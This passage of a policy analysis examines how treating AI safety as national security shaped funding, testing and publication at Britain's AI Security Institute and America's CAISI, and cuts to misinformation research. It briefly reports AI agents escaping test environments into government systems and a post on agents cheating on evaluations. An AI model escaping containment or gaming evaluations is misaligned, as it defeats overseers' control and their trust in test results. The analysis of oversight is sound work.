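| Alignment and control | Early research on loss of control | A grant program for alignment, studies of whether models recognize tests |
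| Persuasion and effects on society | Grants for research on deepfakes and misinformation | A study of political persuasion, a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI |
| Bias | Findings of biased outcomes in early 2024 | Excluded from the remit |

Cyber research is the institute's most visible work. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent, according to the technology site DIGIT. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. By spring 2026 the institute was testing models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. It also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. Two recent open models matched the hacking ability of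 closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

These results are useful to intelligence agencies, but they also count as civilian evaluation when the institute publishes them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared hackers would use it. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings within six days of Anthropic's announcement. A company deciding whether to spend more on cyber defense could use those findings immediately.

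The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which independent evaluators and several other national institutes use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In June 2026 the institute released more of its research software, according to its list of posts. A university group that uses these tools saves months of programming, and no calculation of k includes this support.

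In October 2024 the institute offered grants of up to £200,000 per project for research on protecting society from risks such as deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks. In March 2025 the government announced the first grant fund under the institute's new name, also offering up to £200,000 per project. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists the fund's aims as protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and keeping highly capable systems under human oversight and control. The headline aims no longer mentioned deepfakes or misinformation, and they now included control of AI systems.

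### The Alignment Project

The largest addition to civilian safety work came in July 2025, when AISI launched the Alignment Project. It began with £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon's cloud computing business, Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each and for computing time. In February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined, its funding reached £27 million and the institute announced the first 60 projects in eight countries.

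The project invited proposals from fields that had done little work on AI safety, such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. Complexity theorists study when a weak checker can catch the mistakes of a much stronger problem-solver. A person supervising a very capable model is in roughly the weak checker's position. One proposed solution is to have two models argue over an answer, so the person only has to judge the single step they disagree on.

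None of this work depends on there being an enemy, and most of it can be published. The Center for AI Policy had feared that a security institute would neglect malfunctions, but the institute was paying people to study them. In June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was looking closely at alignment and that the government was supporting this work in particular.

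Advocates of security framing could therefore cite the Alignment Project as open research funded because of a security argument, but that causal link is hard to establish. Loss of control had been part of the institute's purpose since 2023, and the older name would have suited an alignment fund at least as well. Some of the money also came from companies and charities that might have spent it on alignment anyway. If half of the £27 million would have reached alignment researchers another way, the project added £13.5 million to alignment research.

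Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who otherwise praise the institute, advise it against becoming a research funder because its technical staff are already at risk of being overstretched. The institute already funds research, so if the government took this advice and no other body took over the grants, alignment researchers could lose a source of funding for a reason that has little to do with security.

### The persuasion study

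In December 2025, after the renaming, Kobi Hackenburg of AISI and colleagues from several universities published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* in *Science*. Political persuasion might have seemed likely to be dropped, since it comes close to the excluded subject of free speech. In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, the researchers used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues and measured how far the conversations changed people's views.

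In a study of what makes AI models persuasive, extra training aimed at persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. Making a model larger or giving it personal information about the listener mattered less. If an ordinary chatbot moved people by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51 percent increase would raise this to about 12 points.

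The most persuasive models relied mainly on packing their answers with factual claims. The team checked 466,769 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is worrying because a small campaign group that could never build a large model could still use instructions and extra training. The effects may be weaker outside an experiment because participants had agreed to have a political conversation, while most people can close a chatbot that lectures them.

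A study of this size takes a long time to prepare, so the team may well have planned it before the renaming. But the institute remained interested in the subject, and in June 2026 it released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. The institute files it under "Human Influence," but the research also concerns consumer protection, since a customer may mistake a chatbot for a human adviser.

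The new remit also gave some trust-and-safety subjects a larger place. Fraud and child abuse images got a dedicated team, while bias was dropped. Crime was easier to present as security because it has a perpetrator and a ministry that wants it stopped, which a hiring system that marks down women does not.

Research on these harms does not by itself prevent them. In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualized images, according to Westminster Brief. AISI has no power to block a release, and would have none under its old name. The parliamentary committee's first complaint in November 2026 was that Britain still had no definition of acceptable harm from AI. Khlaaf and Myers West make the same complaint about the industry.

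### The October 2026 package

On October 24, 2026, a few days before the annual Budget, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, announced a large set of AI programs in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds the separate items up to £621 million, a total the government did not give.

| Program | £ million |
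|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 |
| Tracking of pathogens and medical countermeasures | 65 |
| Center for finding software vulnerabilities | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 |
| **Security total** | **415** |
| Investment in British AI companies | 60 |
| AI research and procurement | 60 |
| Local partnerships | 30 |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 |
| Chip design academy | 18 |
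| Prize for AI solutions to public problems | 15 |
| **Other total** | **206** |

Security programs received two-thirds of the money, but only the £120 million for AISI was for studying how AI models behave and what risks they pose. The other £295 million in the security group was for protection against biological threats and cyberattacks, often using AI as a tool. The headline of Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) covered the whole package, including the chip design academy, so a reader who took it literally would overestimate spending on AI safety about fivefold.

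If AISI receives the extra £120 million over three years starting in April 2027, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. DSIT's 2025 plan also offers an unusually good estimate of C0, since it records what the institute expected to get before the new money existed. Suppose that everything AISI does counts as civilian safety work and that the extra money arrives by 2030. The institute then receives £360 million over four years instead of £240 million, while other security programs gain £295 million:

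k = (240 − 360) / 295 = −0.41

If only half of AISI's work is open enough to count as civilian, the other half of its increase belongs with security spending:

k = (120 − 180) / (295 + 60) = −0.17

Both results indicate crowding in, but that conclusion depends on the package having taken nothing from civilian safety work elsewhere in government. It also depends on the security framing being the reason for the whole package, which is doubtful.

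The package made the government more dependent on the companies whose models AISI tests. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits and other help for the biosecurity lab, compared with £100 million from the government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) and EconoTimes. AISI also relies on these companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. It lost early access for 17 days in the fall of 2026 after the White House asked companies to withhold new models from British testers. A larger budget does not guarantee access, and the parliamentary committee wants the government to have the legal power to demand it.

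### The directors' letter

On November 29, 2026, AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Burnham asked the institute to publish the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day and quoted it to a parliamentary committee that afternoon.

The directors wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems." They thought it possible, though highly uncertain, that AI capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also said that AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, as companies used AI to build their next models. The Straits Times reported these statements in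 *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The institute's directors used a private letter to the prime minister to describe the limits of alignment and oversight, when they could have asked for help against hackers or terrorists. This is strong evidence that loss of control stayed on the institute's agenda. The government made their warning public. Burnham then proposed making human control of AI the core principle of an international agreement, with independent experts able to check how developers manage risk (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

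Burnham spoke about a danger to humanity and wanted rival powers to agree on limits. Sears thought this way of talking about security made restraint more likely. The same announcement dealt with a recent cyberattack on the British pensions and benefits ministry, so the two kinds of security language appeared together, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had found in American texts.

### Did the security name cause any of this?

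Incidents explain the new money better than the institute's new name does. The institute had used that name for 20 months when the Treasury announced the package, and its planned budget had been flat or falling for most of that time. In 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. On October 13 the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, described rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. The Treasury announced the package 11 days later, and its largest item was biosecurity. Ministers had presumably been planning it for longer, but they had access to the same intelligence. The attack on the benefits ministry came in late November, too late to have influenced the package.

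Incidents and security framing partly overlap as explanations. Governments can treat an AI agent's escape from a test as an engineering failure or as a national security threat, and an institute with close ties to GCHQ may push them toward the second view. The AI Security Institute's interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, was formerly a senior AI official at GCHQ. Still, after the incidents of 2026, the institute would have had a strong case for more money even if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute.

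Both decisions also followed a change of prime minister. Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, seven months before the renaming, and Burnham took over from Keir Starmer three months before the package. New prime ministers and finance ministers often want their own programs. But Labour was also in power when DSIT planned to hold the institute's budget flat, so the change of party cannot explain the increase.

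Foreign policy may be the best explanation for the exclusion of bias. President Trump took office in January 2025 and quickly ordered that American AI be free of "ideological bias." Three days before Kyle's speech, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. A security focus explains why an institute might give bias low priority, but not why ministers made a point of announcing that the institute would stay out of free speech, a subject on which it had done little. The announcement looks more like an attempt to reassure Washington, or critics at home who thought AI safety was a form of censorship.

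If that is right, the security label gave ministers a convenient way to drop research they already had political reasons to drop. Dropping it was still a loss for the people who worked on bias, but Britain might have done so even if the institute had kept "safety" in its name. Australia could provide a rough comparison, because it opened the Australian AI Safety Institute in 2026.

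## The US AI testing center and the classified testing order of June 2026

Britain's institute kept publishing test results after ministers put "security" in its name. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told its American counterpart, which has never had "security" in its name, to stop publishing assessments of AI models. A week earlier, the president had signed an executive order that put the head of an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models the government should examine before anyone else.

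The center is a small unit of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. The order came with no new money, so this case is mostly about who controls information.

### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. According to the department, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, wanted the institute to develop safety and security guidelines, consult civil society and business, and work closely with allies.

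The institute also worked on national security under Biden. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to test models for abilities relevant to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and conventional warfare. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members including the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The Energy Department and ten of its laboratories also joined, as did NIH. The institute chaired the taskforce, which had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026.

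President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In February 2025, his administration targeted the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios (2025). The institute's staff had not been invited to that month's Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that closing the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive.

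The institute survived and in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a statement in which he complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he also promised that the center would keep commercial AI systems secure by national security standards, so national security remained a reason for testing.

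The center expanded its testing in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. It had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers could see what the models could do without them. The agreements also allowed testing in classified facilities, so the center could do classified work a month before the executive order.

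In the fall of 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

The center's mandate is now mostly about security and competition. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It compares American models with those of rival countries and looks for hidden backdoors in foreign ones. It is also supposed to resist foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. The list doesn't include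 bias or the danger that a model will pursue goals of its own. By then, NIST had already removed fairness terms from its agreements with outside researchers.

The center's work may be broader than its mandate, though. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, and its research blog includes a post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is an alignment failure even when no attacker is involved.

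### Money and staff

The center has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a fund for updating the government's computer systems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives the budget as $10 million a year, apparently because it leaves out the loan.

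Britain's institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. It employs about 100 people, so CAISI probably has no more than about 30. The companies' safety documents suggest that this gap in resources matters. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models each list several weaknesses that British testers found, and none that CAISI found. Some of the difference may be because CAISI reported flaws privately.

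| Source of money | Amount ($ million) | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | 10 | In place |
| Appropriation plus half of the loan | 15 | In place for two years |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | 20 | Under consideration in the House Science Committee |
| Great American AI Act | 100 | Discussion draft, not introduced |

The $20 million proposal would give the center only $5 million more than it has while the loan lasts. Some lawmakers wanted closer to $100 million, but a House rule prevented them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Both bills would only authorize the money, and Congress would still have to provide it in a spending bill.

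The smaller bill might do more good by writing the center's duties into law. At present no company or agency has to listen to the center, and a president could abolish it. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. The larger draft would move it and have it license private auditors of AI models. Developers would need an auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. Some lawmakers have discussed putting the center in the Energy, State or War departments instead, partly because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote business. The center would probably get more money but publish less if it moved to the Department of War.

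Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress might do nothing for a while and then, after "some scary thing happens," suddenly want to strengthen the center. This is the usual argument that security framing helps. The spring and summer of 2026 were a fair test of it. Anthropic's Mythos frightened officials enough that they issued an executive order and blocked two models, but five months later the center's appropriation was still $10 million.

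The center has also lost two directors. In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead it, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Most accounts say he was fired or pushed out, but Mitchell withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the center altogether, so he may have lost only the top job. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department told The Next Web (*Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*) that Fall's appointment was always temporary and that it expected to name a successor within weeks. In November, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still running the center as well.

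### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Much of it directs agencies to defend their computer networks against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3 covers the testing of new models. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The process begins with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury, the Department of War (through NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) had 60 days to develop it. They had to consult several White House officials and the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI.

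The same agencies need a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The quoted phrase could mean that the NSA director sets the threshold, decides which models have reached it, or both.

A developer with a model in progress can then ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," which the developer and the government choose together. Early access is meant to let organizations such as banks and utilities strengthen their defenses before hackers can use the model.

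The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to its trusted partners on September 1 and to everyone else on September 15. The government could get it on August 2, six weeks before an independent researcher with no special access could get it.

Developers can refuse to take part, and section 3 expressly does not authorize a mandatory license. An earlier draft reportedly called for 90 days instead of 30.

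The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but deceives its users, or gives a novice good advice on growing a pathogen, would not qualify as a covered model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from safety, in the sense of aligning AI with human values, toward protection against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. A government store of sensitive details about unreleased models could also attract spies.

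The order changed who was in charge more than who took part. NSA and CISA were already members of TRAINS, which the civilian center chaired. Under the order, NSA's director decides and NIST only advises. Some officials complained that a new group was taking over work CAISI already did, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

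The order could still take money from civilian research. It relies on existing appropriations, and it told the White House budget office to find out whether grant programs had money to redirect toward AI that detects software vulnerabilities. k would be 1 if that money would otherwise have gone to open research on alignment, and 0 if it would have gone to older kinds of cybersecurity research. No public figures show how much money moved, or from where.

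### From voluntary review to White House requests

The review is formally voluntary, but the administration soon showed it would act without a developer's agreement. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Secretary made Anthropic suspend foreign access to Mythos and Fable. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

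CAISI had little to do with these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the company withdrew it, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. But the outcome depended on a contest among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing.

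Meanwhile, NSA's role has grown. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but would not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The civilian center's agreements did name the companies, but the Commerce Department later removed the section of its website that described the agreements.

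### The halt to public assessments

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the executive order. The center would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

The officials acted as concern grew that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There is a good case for some secrecy. A criminal could choose which model to use from a report that one completes 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks and another only 20 percent. CAISI often tests models without their safeguards, so its results may describe abilities that ordinary customers never see but that someone who stole the model would have. Secret test questions are also harder to cheat on. A company that knew the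 exact threshold for early review could train its model to score just below it.

These reasons justify leaving out details or delaying a report, but not withholding everything the center learns. Britain's institute works with GCHQ, yet it published its findings on Mythos within days, without apparent harm. In the bird flu dispute, an outside panel judged each paper separately and gave its reasons. CAISI's researchers, by contrast, got one instruction for all their assessments and had no panel to appeal to.

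Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the order's aims and NSA's involvement, but he argued that open findings help the whole field of AI testing and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible." He read the order as letting NSA's director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers, a broader reading than the text requires.

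Budd's best example was CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and May 2026, in which it warned American businesses about security weaknesses. He was arguing for openness on national security grounds, so treating AI safety as national security doesn't always lead to secrecy. His example also suggests that officials would find reports on Chinese models easiest to release.

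### What the center published afterward

In November the Associated Press reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research." That was too broad, as the dates show.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | CAISI publishes an evaluation of DeepSeek's models |
| May 1, 2026 | CAISI publishes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June 9, 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt |
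| June 16, 2026 | The Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, which CAISI later assesses in public |
| July 27, 2026 | NIST announces a new platform for evaluating AI |
| November 8, 2026 | The Associated Press reports that publication has stopped |
| November 24, 2026 | CAISSI publishes a draft on uplift studies |

The GLM-5.2 assessment must have come after the halt began, because the model was not yet public at that point. The assessment's title still uses the name CAISI, so the center probably published it before its name changed in the fall, and therefore before the Associated Press report.

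NIST's platform is weaker evidence. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a source of exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. The platform shows that NIST, the testing center's parent agency, still did public work on evaluation, but a set of tests is different from a report on what the most capable models can do.

The November draft is more useful to outside researchers. An uplift study measures how much an AI system improves people's performance at a task. Suppose 200 people with no laboratory training try to follow a difficult biology procedure, half with access to a model and half with only an ordinary search engine. If 30 people in the first group succeed and 20 in the second, the model has raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. The study's design matters a great deal because the result can change with the choice of participants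 or the time they have. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22, so university researchers can help improve the draft as well as use it.

The later publications are therefore an assessment of a Chinese model and a guide to methods, with no comparable report on a leading American model. This fits a narrower claim in the ABC News report, that the center had stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing.

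Officials may have exempted foreign models, which are openly available and whose faults are convenient for American companies to point out. Or they may have approved the GLM-5.2 report as a single exception. Either way, the public can now learn more from the center about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about the weaknesses of the American models most Americans use.

How much the public lost depends on what the center would otherwise have published. The Congressional Research Service points out that the center's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to models but made no provision for public transparency. Most of its 40 evaluations may never have been meant for the public. The center had been publishing only a modest number of reports, but the halt came when models were becoming much more capable and more people had reason to read them.

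### NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, criticizes the order for having the NSA's director both help set the standard and judge whether a model meets it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, nobody outside the process can find it.

A mistake in the benchmark could easily change which models are reviewed early. Suppose the threshold is success on half of 40 hacking tasks, but five of the tasks are faulty and impossible to complete. A model that completes 19 of the other 35 succeeds on 54 percent of the working tasks but only 48 percent of all 40, so it isn't reviewed early. If the benchmark were public, researchers would probably notice that every model fails the same five tasks.

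Liu suggests that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers have secure buildings and suitable staff, and do not depend on money from AI companies. Government officials would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because companies currently cannot tell why they were left out.

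Outside assessors would help catch errors, but many of these centers depend on the Pentagon, which NSA is part of. They would therefore be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the companies. They would also report in secret, so independent researchers would learn nothing from them. Publishing the criteria for partners would improve openness more and carry less risk, because an attacker would learn very little from a list of qualifications.

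The rest of the framework is secret too. The White House said it had finished the voluntary rules by August 1 but did not publish them. On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the complete text, the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal basis in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). It sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices on September 1.

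That month the administration agreed to produce records. It then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter from Cairncross's office, which had also been responsible for halting CAISI's reports.

In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them. The requests to OpenAI and the order to Anthropic partly support this claim. But without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether it gives officials that power or whether they acted separately from it. The case for secrecy is weakest for a list of participating companies or a statement of legal authority because, unlike the test questions, neither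 could help an attacker.

### British testers and the White House

In September the same office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners, and gave as a reason that "they're American companies."

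The order's 30-day window similarly lets the American government see a model before any other trusted partner. The request applied that idea to an allied government. The official called this the policy for every new frontier model, but British testers had examined Mythos in April and found flaws in GPT-5.6.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The loss of access is usually put at 17 days, which is the time between two newspaper reports. The real gap was longer, because Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts the episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

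The request also came at a busy time, with Anthropic launching Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launching GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. British testers could presumably use the public versions afterward, but they would have missed the chance to find flaws while the companies could still fix them before release. The British had found flaws in earlier American models, so a request meant to make American products more secure may have made them less secure.

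The quick reversal is some evidence against Leicht's claim that securitization is very hard to undo. But an informal request is easier to withdraw than a classification rule, and the administration could repeat it just as easily.

White House officials recently asked the testing center's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress the center's findings to please the industry. Others think a direct line to the president's staff could bring the center influence and perhaps money. Both could happen at once. The center's funding could grow while only the White House reads its reports, which would hurt everyone else who used them.

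### Was security the cause?

Some of the center's troubles began before the government started treating AI safety as national security. The planned firings of February 2025 came 16 months before the executive order, under an administration that saw safety work as an obstacle to innovation. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the administration's first year as a systematic effort to dismantle what Biden had built. Alarm about Mythos came later and led the government to do more testing. The focus on security also doesn't readily explain the center's small appropriation, because nobody has shown that Congress would have given it more under a different label.

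National security work may even have saved the center. An administration hostile to "safety" kept a unit that could test for cyberattacks and compare American models with Chinese ones, and TRAINS continued to expand. If the center would otherwise have closed, its C0 was close to zero and everything it still publishes is a gain. This is plausible, but it depends on a guess about what Lutnick would have done with an institute that had no security work.

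Hostility to Anthropic explains other events better. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose," and Burns lost the directorship partly because he had worked there. The dispute would have hurt a former employee's prospects whether or not the government treated AI safety as national security. It may also have made officials more willing to block Mythos and Fable.

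But it cannot explain the request to limit GPT-5.6, the September request to OpenAI, or the pause in publication, which covered every company's models. Security is the most direct explanation for all three, because officials cited it for both requests and linked the pause to the security order.

Rivalry within the administration is harder to rule out. The order was a victory for Bessent and Cairncross, and control over test results brings influence. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also attributes the lack of trust in the government's oversight to weakened agencies, contradictory views on regulation and the influence of outside interests. An official who wanted to take over CAISI's work for any of these reasons could use a security argument, which would be hard to rebut without access to classified evidence.

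Officials described the pause in publishing reports as temporary, while they put the order into effect. The framework was finished by August 1, but in November the center was still not publishing reports on leading American models. Any need to protect particular tests or unpatched systems should have weakened over those three months, at least for older models. If the center still cannot publish results for models that companies have replaced, control over information will explain the pause better than the danger of releasing it.

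## Cuts to trust-and-safety, fairness and misinformation research

Researchers who studied online falsehoods and biased algorithms had already lost much of their federal support by June 2026, when the White House began restricting what the American testing center could publish. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American university research outside medicine, started ending grants on misinformation in April 2025. Social media companies began cutting the staff who deal with abuse and false claims in 2022, when few politicians were calling AI a threat to the nation.

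Tech Policy Press argues that a "national security lens" changes research agendas as well as relations between governments, and cites Britain's renamed institute as an example. Political opposition to content moderation and diversity programs, or a wish to save money, could also explain the American cuts.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of cuts. If security framing was responsible, the cuts should have followed the security turn, some of the money should have gone to security programs, and security agencies should have done well. Opponents of content moderation would have cut anything they associated with it, even inside a security agency. Officials who only wanted to save money would have cared much less about the subject of the research.

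### The platforms cut first

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Figures that Australia's online safety regulator obtained from the company show that by May 2023 it had cut its trust-and-safety workforce, including contractors, by 30 percent, and the number of engineers working on trust and safety by 80 percent. Musk said that the company's whole staff had also shrunk by about 80 percent, so the engineering cuts look like part of general cost-cutting, although Musk also disliked the previous owners' moderation rules and let many banned users return.

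Other companies were reducing staff at the same time. Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in early 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts.

Politics played a larger part in later cuts. In 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a leading center for research on online falsehoods, lost most of its staff after facing lawsuits and a congressional investigation over claims that it had helped the government censor Americans. Its work on child safety continued elsewhere at Stanford. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking program, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. None of these decisions depended on treating AI as a security threat.

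### The NSF grants

On April 18, 2025, NSF published new priorities and began canceling active research grants. It first canceled about 430, worth $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Nearly two dozen dealt with disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled physical systems, or CyberCorps, a scholarship program that trains cybersecurity staff for the government. If those grants were of average size, they were worth about $18 million, or 6 percent of the total. Many of the others aimed to bring underrepresented groups into science.

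The total grew, but estimates vary widely. The Guardian (2025) reported in November that NSF had abandoned nearly 2,000 grants midway and reinstated 420. Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks canceled grants, put the lost funding at $693 million in its *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026). Griffin's *DOGE Terminated 1,752 NSF Grants Worth $1.4 Billion* (2026) gives a figure twice as large, probably because it includes money that researchers had already spent. These totals cover every subject, so they greatly overstate the loss to trust-and-safety research.

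NSF's stated reasons had little to do with security. NSF (2025) cited a January 20, 2025 presidential action on free speech and said it would not support anti-misinformation research that "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans. It also said agencies had to spend taxpayers' money efficiently. The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025) quotes no security reason either.

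Cost-cutting explains the cancellations better than security does, but it doesn't explain the choice of grants. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, had arrived at NSF on April 14, and several people at the agency told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE had driven the cancellations. But by Griffin's count, NSF's education directorate lost 839 grants worth $888 million, which was 63 percent of the total value of the cancelled grants, even though the directorate receives only about an eighth of NSF's budget. Officials who only wanted savings would have had little reason to concentrate on it. It seems that DOGE pushed for cuts, and that opposition to diversity programs and misinformation research determined much of what was cut.

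There is also no sign that the money moved to AI security, and the cancellations included security research and training. NSF named AI as a priority, so some of the money may have gone to other AI research.

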